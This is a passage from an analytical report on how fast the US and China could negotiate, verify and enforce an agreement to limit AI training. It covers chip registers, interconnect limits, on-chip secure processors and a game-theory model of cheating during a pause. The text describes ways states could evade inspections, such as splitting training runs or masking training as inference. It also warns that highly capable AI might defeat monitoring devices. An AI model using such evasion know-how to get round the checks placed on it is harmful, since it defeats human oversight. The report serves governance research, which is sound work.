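These accounts don't mention a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

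Trump's "joint guardrails" come closest to an agreement in principle, since they are a public commitment to act together. But they include no goal that negotiators could turn into a text, and the commitment is in tension with his statement in Shenzhen that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. American policymakers as a group had probably not reached their risk awareness moment, although some had. VOA quotes Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

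The dispute over chips also supports Friedman's doubts about the bargain. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Still, the two governments kept talking about AI during the dispute, and the incident channel could give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information before they try anything harder.

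Other parts of the relationship have moved slowly too. The board that Trump and Xi created in May to lower tariffs first met about six months later, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Tariffs on non-sensitive goods are a far easier subject than AI training, and both governments have negotiated over them for decades.

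Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. It would be a surprise if they opened formal negotiations there on limits to AI training. If they did, they would sign around the start of December 2027 at the pace of New START. At the pace of INF, they would sign in September 2029, eight months into the next president's term. Guest's four years would end in December 2030, if we generously count the Miami meeting as the risk awareness moment. All three dates assume that the talks succeed.

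## How soon could verification of an AI agreement work?

Even if the United States and China signed at the pace of New START, neither could rely on the deal until it could check the other's data centres. How long that takes depends on what they want to know. Inspectors could start locating a country's AI chips within months, but finding out what the chips are computing takes more equipment, much of it still under development.

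*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each verification method would take to design and put in place. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. They assume that every major power has the kind of political will that the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their estimates leave out most of the delay that reluctant governments would cause and are better read as fast cases than as forecasts.

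### Counting chips needs only access

To locate AI chips, each country would declare the data centres that hold them, count the chips and keep a register of who owns them. Foreign inspectors would visit, compare a random sample of chips with the register and install cameras so that no one could remove chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately because the technology exists. They think the register could take up to a year, and jointly guarded entrances, which American and Soviet monitors once used for missiles, up to two.

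Fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Existing chips are harder to find, since there were already millions of them in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

The AI Futures Project is fairly confident that most existing chips could be found. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project thinks about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Investigators would trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2040*, reports that the project estimates the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

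Whether 98.5% is enough depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. Scher and Thiergart say governments must account for "nearly all" AI chips and confirm that those chips aren't being used for such a project. As an invented example, suppose the world has ten million AI chips and a dangerous training run takes 100,000. Inspectors must then account for more than 99% of the world's chips. Finding 98.5% would leave 150,000 missing, enough for the run if one government held at least 100,000 of them. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third, the necessary share rises to about 99.7%. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so a share that was enough one year might not be enough the next.

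The type of agreement also matters. The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects that Plan A eventually permits. Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the covert project would only have to overtake a frontier that had stopped advancing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a harder case, in which both governments know of an algorithm so efficient that each could run superintelligence on hardware the other could not find. Counting chips would then provide very little reassurance.

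Looking for secret data centres is a weak substitute for tracking chips. Satellite images can reveal large construction projects, but it is hard to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one in them. A cheating government could also split a training run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each. A determined state could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Inspectors would do better to combine the chip register with interviews, protection for whistleblowers and some tracking of the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to build advanced AI or its chips.

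All of this requires the government that hosts the chips to agree to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings. There are precedents. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared those of nuclear weapon bases. Tracking new chips from the factory also requires cooperation from other places in the supply chain, above all Taiwan. Military sites would be the hardest to open, so Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on them.

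The main weakness of a chip count is that it doesn't show whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Inspectors could, however, confirm a complete shutdown of a data centre almost as soon as they arrived, because a chip that draws no power cannot train anything. Scher and Thiergart consider a shutdown suitable only for an emergency or a short transition, because hospitals, banks and other users would lose the AI running there.

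### Showing that a data centre is not training

Plan A tries to avoid that drawback. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that the initial pause would probably rely on "inference-only verification", which means checking that a data centre is running existing models and not training new ones. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how much they reveal and how long they take.

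The quickest method is probably to restrict the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering questions in text. Technicians could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors would check the cabling, cameras would watch for changes, and no country would have to show its code to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and may be one of the best options if governments need verification soon. But it could block permitted work with images and video, and a new training method that needed less communication might get around it.

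Another method is to measure each chip's electricity use and compare it with the pattern for permitted work. On its own this is easy to fool, because a cheater could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it perhaps 20%. Inspectors can make it more reliable by reading the code while they record the normal pattern, then leaving and watching only the measurements. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take less than two years. The inspectors would see valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a while with limited contact with home. Fast progress could make those secrets obsolete within months, although a pause in AI development would presumably keep them valuable longer.

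A data centre could also log everything its chips do and let a verifier rerun samples of the work in a separate facility that both governments trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. The verifier only needs to account for enough computing that the unexplained hours could not add up to a forbidden run. In an invented example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and a forbidden run takes ten million, so the verifier must account for more than 62 million, or 86%. If ten such data centres could train one model together, verification would be much more demanding, because the verifier would have to account for 98.6% of their combined chip-hours. The trusted facility would also be hard to set up, because neither government would want its code on machines that the other might have tampered with. Scher and Thiergart warn that resolving this could take years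 of collaboration.

A more flexible option is to seal a small secure processor in a tamper-proof box with each AI chip or server. The processor could record what the chip does or stop it from doing certain things, and the box could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and about another year to manufacture the devices and fit them to existing chips.

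Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology is similar. If it covers only design and testing, installation would take more time. In Plan A, companies develop AI under joint controls from 2030. If development and installation take two to three years, serious work would have to start in 2027 or early 2028, no later than the earliest date on which the scenario's president decides to seek a deal. Some of this work has begun, and the Astral Codex Ten author has recommended grants to organisations doing it. If governments waited for a deal in 2029 before funding the rest, the devices would be in place in 2031 or 2032. Until then, the pause would have to depend on counting chips, restricting connections or switching chips off.

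Governments would have to consent to more than they would for a chip count, because each would have to let its rival help design or inspect equipment that sits beside its best chips. Both would look for hidden backdoors. Money is probably a smaller obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The devices also would not cover chips that nobody has found, so governments would still need the near-complete register.

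During a takeoff, even a perfect check for training would miss research done by existing AI models, which can design algorithms and plan experiments without any new training. A data centre using these models as researchers could pass any inspection that only checks that its chips are running inference. Large experiments would be harder to hide, but a government worried about AI-driven research would also need rules on how companies use their models. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand attack by highly capable AI. A device that was secure at the Automated Coder milestone might not be secure a year later.

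Building the monitoring into new AI chips would be more secure in the long run, but it would take roughly two to five years. Engineers have to design and test the chips, and manufacturers then have to make enough of them to replace a large share of those already in use.

### What inspectors could verify today and in five years

The most systematic assessment comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which kinds of agreement governments could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

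| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
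| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of what the United States and China have discussed so far, such as sharing information about risks and incidents, belongs in the first row, while a limit on training belongs in the fifth. Harack and colleagues think rules for data centres could become verifiable within "a few years" if governments made a serious effort, including installing special-purpose monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified. Weapons remain difficult to verify even after five years because they move around and armed forces will not let rivals examine them closely.

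The "no" for data centres today seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Aaron Scher contributed to both reports, and most of the difference comes from their assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, and the treaty may have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart let governments make up for missing technology by granting more access. An agreement that needed both strict rules and strict secrecy would have to wait for the new hardware, but governments frightened enough to grant that access could start with something simpler.

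### Setting up the inspectorate

Even with a verification method, someone has to recruit inspectors, agree on procedures and arrange visits. The Bristol report on Guest's CHARTS proposal estimated that this would take six to twelve months after the agreement took effect, with the first audit at about six months. It suggested that proper enforcement might begin in one to three months with preparation and help from industry. For example, Nvidia could start monitoring how customers use its chips before any law required it.

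The report's author said the first-audit estimate was based on intuition, and the other two figures are also rough guesses. Past treaties offer some support for the faster one, since INF inspectors started work a month after the treaty entered into force, but only after long preparation. The Bristol report cited how quickly governments had created inspection bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but acknowledged that creating a body is not the same as making it work.

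These estimates are most believable for counting chips. CHARTS would also have needed monitoring mechanisms on the chips themselves, and even a fully staffed inspectorate with a clear mandate could not use them until they existed. The estimates also start when the agreement takes effect, so any months spent on ratification must be added to get V.

### Would governments accept crude checks at first?

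The timetable depends most on how much checking governments would demand before they stopped training. They could stop within months of signing if a register, some inspectors and restricted connections were enough, but could wait years if they insisted on secure processors next to nearly every chip.

Baker favours building an incomplete system early and giving it the authority to close gaps quickly once governments want to. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Some of the earlier limits on long-range weapons had no inspectors, because each side relied on satellites and presumably spies.

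That record is encouraging, but satellites can't detect what a chip is computing the way they could detect missile silos. Governments accepted crude checks on long-range weapons partly because they could carry them out themselves. With AI, they would have to depend much more on what the other side let them see.

Early nuclear safeguards also show the risk of relying on a crude system. They concentrated on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Baker notes that in every such case, the country abandoned its weapons programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon. So the crude system lasted long enough for governments to improve it.

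The argument for waiting is that weak checks may encourage cheating. A government has less reason to comply if it expects to escape detection, and it has a reason to cheat first if it suspects its rival of cheating. Scher and Thiergart expect states to be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade an AI agreement. They want verification and enforcement to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Basic measures, such as a few cameras and a spreadsheet, would probably not achieve this.

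Kokotajlo doubts that the choice will be this clear-cut. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials were constantly in touch and worked out the details as they went. He imagines hundreds of people in each government doing the same for AI, with no single moment when they sign a treaty and go home to implement it. The wartime allies did not trust each other either, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. But they were fighting a common enemy and did not have to prove to each other that they were holding back, whereas an AI agreement would depend on that proof.

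Whether crude verification is good enough should depend on how much a cheater could gain before inspectors closed the gap. Three months of secret work normally produces about three months of progress, but if AI has made research ten times as fast, it produces two and a half years' worth. A weakness that two governments could tolerate before takeoff might therefore be intolerable halfway through it. This makes crude verification much safer for governments that start early than for those that wait until they are frightened.

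The lead times from Scher and Thiergart and the Bristol report give very different values of V for the two approaches. The table assumes that the agreement takes effect as soon as governments sign it:

| What governments insist on | V if they start work at signature | V if they finish development beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips, inspectors and cameras | Up to 12 months | 1 to 3 months |
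| Secure processors fitted to existing chips | 2 to 3 years | About 1 year |
| Monitoring built into new chips | 2 to 5 years | More than 1 year |

The last column does not fall to zero because engineers cannot fit devices to a rival's chips until the rival lets them in, even if they developed the devices before the agreement. Manufacturing the devices in advance would save some of that year for existing chips, if governments were willing to pay for equipment they might never use.

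Insisting on rigorous checks could also lengthen S, because governments may refuse to sign a limit they cannot verify. Harack and colleagues argue that new methods for verifying missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible. If governments won't sign an AI agreement without verification, research on it before talks begin would lead to earlier signing as well as earlier inspections.

In the invented history that introduced the inequality, governments sign in month 18 and the usable window closes in month 24. If they have prepared well and accept a chip count and restricted connections, verification starts working between month 19 and month 21, in time to stop training. If they refuse to stop until secure processors are in place, they are still waiting in month 30, six months after the window closes, even if the processors were developed beforehand. They could instead pause relying on the chip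 count and restricted connections, and install the processors during the pause, but those cruder checks would have to hold for nine to eleven months.

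## How fast must enforcement work, and how long can it stay credible?

Even after inspections begin, either government may still cheat by working on AI in secret. The response window is the time available for the other government to respond before that work succeeds. An agreement stays credible only while both governments expect a response to any breach within that window.

### Detection, decision and response

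Detection lasts from the first day of secret work until the other government has evidence it believes. Decision lasts until its leaders choose a response, and response lasts until that choice takes effect, for instance when its own companies are training again. Each step has to wait for the one before, so their lengths add up:

**detection + decision + response < response window**

Suppose the window is eight months. Inspectors find a hidden training run after five months, ministers argue about the evidence for two, and companies need two more to restart. The response takes nine months, one month too long, even though no stage was especially slow. Better inspectors could have saved that month, as could leaders agreeing in advance on what counted as a breach.

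American officials planned for START, the predecessor of New START, in much the same way. Gan cites a 1989 government paper that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. In practice, the decision can take longest. Washington was able to take more than four years over its INF accusation against Russia, but a secret AI project might be finished in a quarter of that time.

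Plan A makes the response very fast. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new computers. The US could also build new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's in a third country without bloodshed. Friedman doubts that this would be stable, because a government might be tempted to seize or sabotage such valuable and deliberately vulnerable buildings first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

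The plan offers much less on how decisions would be made. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a scene in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve and American ones are alarmed, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The essay objects that there is no procedure between noticing a problem and destroying the rival's computers. Radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning about AI might be a judgment from experts who are known to disagree with each other.

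One of the scenario's writers replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. That may be true, but the weeks the presidents spend arguing leave less time to respond.

### Why closing a six-month gap can take a year

Gan's November 2026 paper, the source of the 18-month takeoff equation, also estimates how long the response window is. Its model has two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. That lag is realistic, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

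In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up after the leader halts. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. At the start, learning from the leader provides 81% of the follower's progress, and each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own, slower research.

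When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the relationship is

**catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u**

where *u* is the amount of progress from copying divided by the amount from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that copies nothing has a *u* of zero, and the ratio is then 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. At a *u* of 3.9, copying provides 80% of progress and the ratio is 2.

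The 12-month figure is an assumption, however. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. If the lag were actually eight months and the catch-up time still 12, that share would be only 58%. Nobody has measured it directly.

### The window shrinks while everyone complies

If both countries pause, neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that cheats on the first day, but much more computing power to close it with.

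| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Time to catch the leader | Detection rate needed to deter it, per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

A fixed standard for inspectors therefore becomes too slow over time. Inspectors who can reliably expose any secret project within ten months are fast enough on the first day. A year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months to overtake the leader, so inspectors who take ten months would report it too late.

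The last two columns come from a game in which each country chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Gan values each outcome in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0, as in a race.

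A cheater therefore risks a payoff of 2.5 for a chance at 3.2, and gets 1.0 if the attempt fails. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. To reach that chance, inspectors need a detection rate of 3.2% a month if they have 12 months to find the project, or 6.7% a month if they have 5.74 months.

A country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 0.27 for each percentage point of monthly detection, so neither country will pay for a rate above 5.56%. That rate deters cheating only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months to detect it. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from pausing. By month 24, paying for that monitoring would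 leave them with 0.70, less than they would get from racing.

Deterrence in this sense is a weak standard. It makes cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the chance of success to 10% on the first day would take a detection rate of about 19% a month, more than three times what either country would pay for (this reference's own arithmetic). A cautious defence ministry would probably find Gan's standard hard to accept.

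### What moves the date

Gan reruns the example with different terms. The window an agreement needs is the shortest one in which affordable monitoring still deters cheating.

| Case | Window needed | Window at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Verified joint safety research | 5.44 months | 12.0 months | 25.5 |
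| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 months | 12.0 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.79 months | 12.0 months | Never |
| Follower has the leader's computing power | 6.89 months | 4.4 months | Never |

In the safety case, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check both this commitment and the pause. The follower would catch up as fast as before. But a safer pause is worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. The commitment has to lapse if either side cheats. Otherwise, it would make cheating safer too.

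Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the amount each country is willing to buy, and the agreement still holds when the model stops at month 31.8. The model stops there because a new cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart at the end of Gan's proposed 36-month pause. Doubling the cost halves the amount each country will buy, and deterrence then needs a window of almost 14 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time has ever been.

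In the last case, the follower has as much computing power as the leader. It does not depend on copying, so it does not slow down as it catches up, and the leader loses its main protection. The follower makes up the missing six months of progress in 4.4 months, because computing power has grown since the leader did that work. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let this agreement start, because 3.45 months is less than 4.4, but by this report's own arithmetic it would last only about five months.

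Each month the leader takes to decide whether to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. The main example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors report, which puts the last workable date at month 18.9. If the leader needs one month to decide, that date moves to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. Plan A's lack of a decision procedure therefore looks like a serious gap.

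### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan warns that month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. He has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and modest changes to them move the date a lot. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the outcome of a race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from pausing and the date falls to month 10.8. At 45%, it rises to month 25.7.

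The assumption that overtaking the leader's frozen models wins something decisive is more worrying. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes those models, but the leader then restarts on schedule and still gets first to AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If getting there first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating and this clock matters much less. The clock still matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks or some military purpose. That is plausible, but we can't establish it from the model.

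The leader might also cheat, and Gan assumes the follower would have a fixed 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as chips accumulate, it can close before the leader's window does and end the agreement in month 12.4.

The threat to restart must also be believable, and fear of catastrophe can undermine it. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's takeoff scenario. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so monitoring can't deter anyone until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. In that scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing is much safer, the agreement hardly gets started, because the countries gain too little from pausing.

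Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, and leaves out what a country loses when foreign inspectors learn its secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider that loss a main reason arms control is so rare. In the main example, the agreement becomes impossible from the first day if the cost of monitoring rises by about 74%. Governments guarding their best algorithms and military data centres could easily value the damage from exposure at more than that increase. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, which rules out false alarms and disputed evidence.

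All of this comes from one recent preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations. He checked the output and published the code, but other researchers have had little time to examine the work. The direction of the main result seems more reliable than its date, because cheating gets faster if chips keep accumulating during a pause, whatever anyone's payoffs are.

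When Gan lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 36, the last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, partly because he keeps the follower's lag and catch-up time the same in both cases. Even so, a government expecting a slow takeoff should not assume that a pause would last longer.

### What a cap on chip production would change

In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up by cheating shrinks as computing power grows, and a cap on chips could prevent this. If neither country could add chips once the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whether it cheated on the first day or three years later, and Gan's main result would no longer hold.

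A looser cap might be nearly as good. If factories kept making chips at the rate of the pause's first month, the stock would grow steadily instead of doubling every six months. The follower's catch-up time would then take about nine years to fall to 6.89 months. These figures are this reference's own calculations with Gan's equations. They leave out hidden factories, better chip designs and secret progress in algorithms, any of which could shorten the catch-up time.

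A freeze would delay the follower much less if both sides had equal computing power. The follower would then catch up in 5.1 months instead of 4.4, which is still less than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. Chip limits help most when one side is clearly ahead, but that is also when the side that is behind has the most reason to reject them.

Computing power would keep growing through Plan A's five-year pause, so in Gan's main example enforcement would stop being credible before the end of the second year. To stay credible much longer, the plan would need cheap monitoring, joint safety research or limits on chips. Its kill switches would also help by speeding up the response.

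### How much warning should a departing country give?

A country can also leave an agreement openly. Finke's paper on withdrawal rules recommends four months' notice under a hypothetical agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train an AI.

The notice period for leaving the agreement is based on how quickly someone could build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The members want to be able to leave before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. If members had to give a year's notice, they might still be waiting to leave when the outsider began training.

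A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had compared. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years and the Paris climate agreement requires one, while START required six months and New START three. Finke's reasoning implies an even shorter notice period if construction gets faster. If every country able to build frontier AI joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

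The remaining countries would prefer more than four months' notice, but an open departure with that much notice is still less dangerous than a secret one. The departing country must keep complying until the notice expires, and its rivals can use the time to prepare. A notice requirement doesn't protect them from a government that cheats secretly.

Finke's clause could even protect a country that cheats. If a wronged country could lawfully resume training only by withdrawing with four months' notice, those months would count as response time. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time would then have to be at least 10.9 months. By this reference's own estimate from his figures, the catch-up time falls below that in about the fourth month of the pause. An agreement with Finke's clause would therefore need a separate right to respond immediately to a proven breach.

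Finke would also give the agreement a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. But AI companies that expected no extension would spend the last years getting ready to race, and any idle chips they stockpiled would shorten Gan's window.

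### Would Plan A survive ten years?

Plan A does not expect the agreement to be especially durable. According to Friedman, its own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, assuming it happens at all. He reports that individual authors put the chance of it happening at only 3% to 15%.

If the deal is made in 2029, the ten-year period ends in 2039, a year before the planned restart. At a constant annual rate, a 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year, which gives about a one-in-three chance of failure before the pause begins in 2035 (this reference's own arithmetic). A constant rate may understate the risk in later years, because on Gan's account the danger grows during the pause as chips accumulate. The 48% is also not the chance of an all-out race, because "seriously impaired" includes cases in which much of the agreement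 survives.

A planned restart is partly a response to this problem. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. The plan is therefore to resume development at a chosen time rather than after the pause collapses.

The AI Futures Project is fairly relaxed about cheating in the meantime. A reader commenting on its website quotes the scenario as giving a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning, which would make it not worth attempting. Under Gan's payoffs, a country should not cheat if its chance of success is below 68%, so a chance under 10% would be low enough to deter it. The reader objects that China could gain just by slowing the United States down, even if its secret project never won. That objection is fair if the United States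 responds slowly. If the United States restarts development promptly, China loses the benefit of the slowdown, and a small secret project looks like a poor reason to risk that.

Friedman worries that even a government that never cheats may leave an agreement, because a new leader may see no reason to stay once the technology and the balance of power have changed. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, along with withdrawal periods and outside help in settling disputes. Such an agreement would be easier to sustain through a change of president, but it would do less to stop a takeoff that had already begun.

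## Which stages fit inside a takeoff of one, three or ten years?

The table assumes that governments become alarmed and open talks on the day takeoff begins, and that an agreement can still help until the day takeoff ends. Both assumptions are generous, and they make H zero and W equal to the whole test length in the inequality. The table applies the treaty record, the verification lead times and the enforcement model to each stage. "Only if prepared" means that governments would need either a legal shortcut past one of the steps or something ready before takeoff, such as a draft text or trained inspectors.

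| Stage | One year | Eighteen months | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | Fits: one summit can produce it | Fits: the Baruch Plan got this far in under seven months | Fits: leaves over two years to write a text | Fits: the danger is that a later leader drops it |
| Signature | Only if prepared: New START took 11.5 months with an older treaty to copy | Only if prepared: leaves about six months more than New START needed | Only if prepared: INF took 33 months and Guest expects 48 | Fits: Guest's interval ends at eight years |
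| Entry into force | Only if prepared: the text must bind on signature | Only if prepared: New START took 21.5 months with ratification | Only if prepared: INF took 39 months | Fits: provided few states have to ratify |
| Working verification | Does not fit: even trained inspectors need a month or more after signature | Only if prepared: a chip count could work from about month 13 | Only if prepared: secure processors take about a year after signature | Fits: long enough to build monitoring into new chips |
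| Enforcement | Does not fit: nobody has reliable findings to act on | Does not fit: about five months remain to catch and answer a breach | Only if prepared: governments must agree on responses in advance | Only if prepared: growing stocks of chips shorten the response window |

If governments started from nothing, a one-year takeoff would leave time for an agreement in principle and little else, though they could still verify a complete shutdown within the year. A ten-year takeoff is long enough for every stage, but extra years do not help enforcement as they do the other stages, because enforcement gets harder the longer a pause lasts.

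### The signature row in numbers

On a lognormal curve with Guest's median of four years and interval of two to eight, the chance of signature within *t* years is

**Φ( ln(t/4) / 0.421 )**

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For three years, ln(3/4) is −0.288, or 0.68 standard deviations below the middle, and about 25% of the curve lies below that point.

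The four-year estimate may be too long. The Bristol report's first guess was one to two years, so the right-hand column of the next table uses a median of eighteen months. With the same relative spread, 90% of cases fall between nine months and three years. All signature and verification probabilities in this section are this reference's own calculations from forecasters' judgements, mostly from 2023. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that serious talks happen and that the risk awareness moment comes as takeoff starts.

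| Takeoff length | Chance of signature in time, median four years | Chance of signature in time, median eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.05% | 17% |
| Eighteen months | 1% | 50% |
| Three years | 25% | 95% |
| Ten years | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which takeoff length will occur, so the next step is to weight these chances by a takeoff forecast. Davidson gave a 10% chance that the takeoff in AI research lasts under a year, 30% that it lasts under three and 70% that it lasts under ten. He therefore put 40% on the range between three and ten years without saying where in that range. If all those takeoffs lasted barely three years, an agreement would have a 25% chance of arriving in time. If they lasted nearly ten, it would have a 98.5% chance. Treating every range this way gives a lower and an upper bound:

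**lower: 0.2 × 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.247 + 0.3 × 0.985 = 39%**

**upper: 0.1 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.247 + 0.4 × 0.985 + 0.3 × 1 = 74%**

The same method works for Davidson's forecast with the much lower training requirement, which covers tasks across the whole economy, and for Lifland's more recent odds. All three results assume for now that takeoff length and negotiating time are independent.

| Takeoff forecast | Signature before takeoff ends, median four years | Signature before takeoff ends, median eighteen months |
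|---|---|---|
| Davidson, AI research tasks | 39% to 74% | 71% to 91% |
| Davidson, the economy's tasks, lower training requirement | 15% to 37% | 34% to 65% |
| Lifland, Automated Coder to superintelligence | 25% to 47% | 44% to 74% |

Most of the chance of success comes from slow takeoffs. Takeoffs of more than ten years, which Davidson thought 30% likely, contribute about 30 of the 39 percentage points in the first lower bound. Given faster progress since 2023, that 30% likelihood is probably too high, and so are the estimates in the first row.

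Guest also gave serious talks only a 40% chance of happening. Multiplying the first row by 0.4 lowers it to 16% to 30% for the four-year median and 29% to 36% for the eighteen-month one. Faster negotiation cannot raise these figures above 40% unless serious talks become more likely.

Even if the parties sign in time, they cannot yet check each other's compliance, and whether they can do so before takeoff ends depends heavily on preparation. With a three-year takeoff, talks that last a median of eighteen months and a text that binds on signature, verification works before takeoff ends in 92% of cases if inspectors can count chips within three months of signature. If governments instead insist on secure processors, which take about two and a half years to develop, and start developing them only at signature, the figure is under 1%.

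### Why the two timetables are not independent

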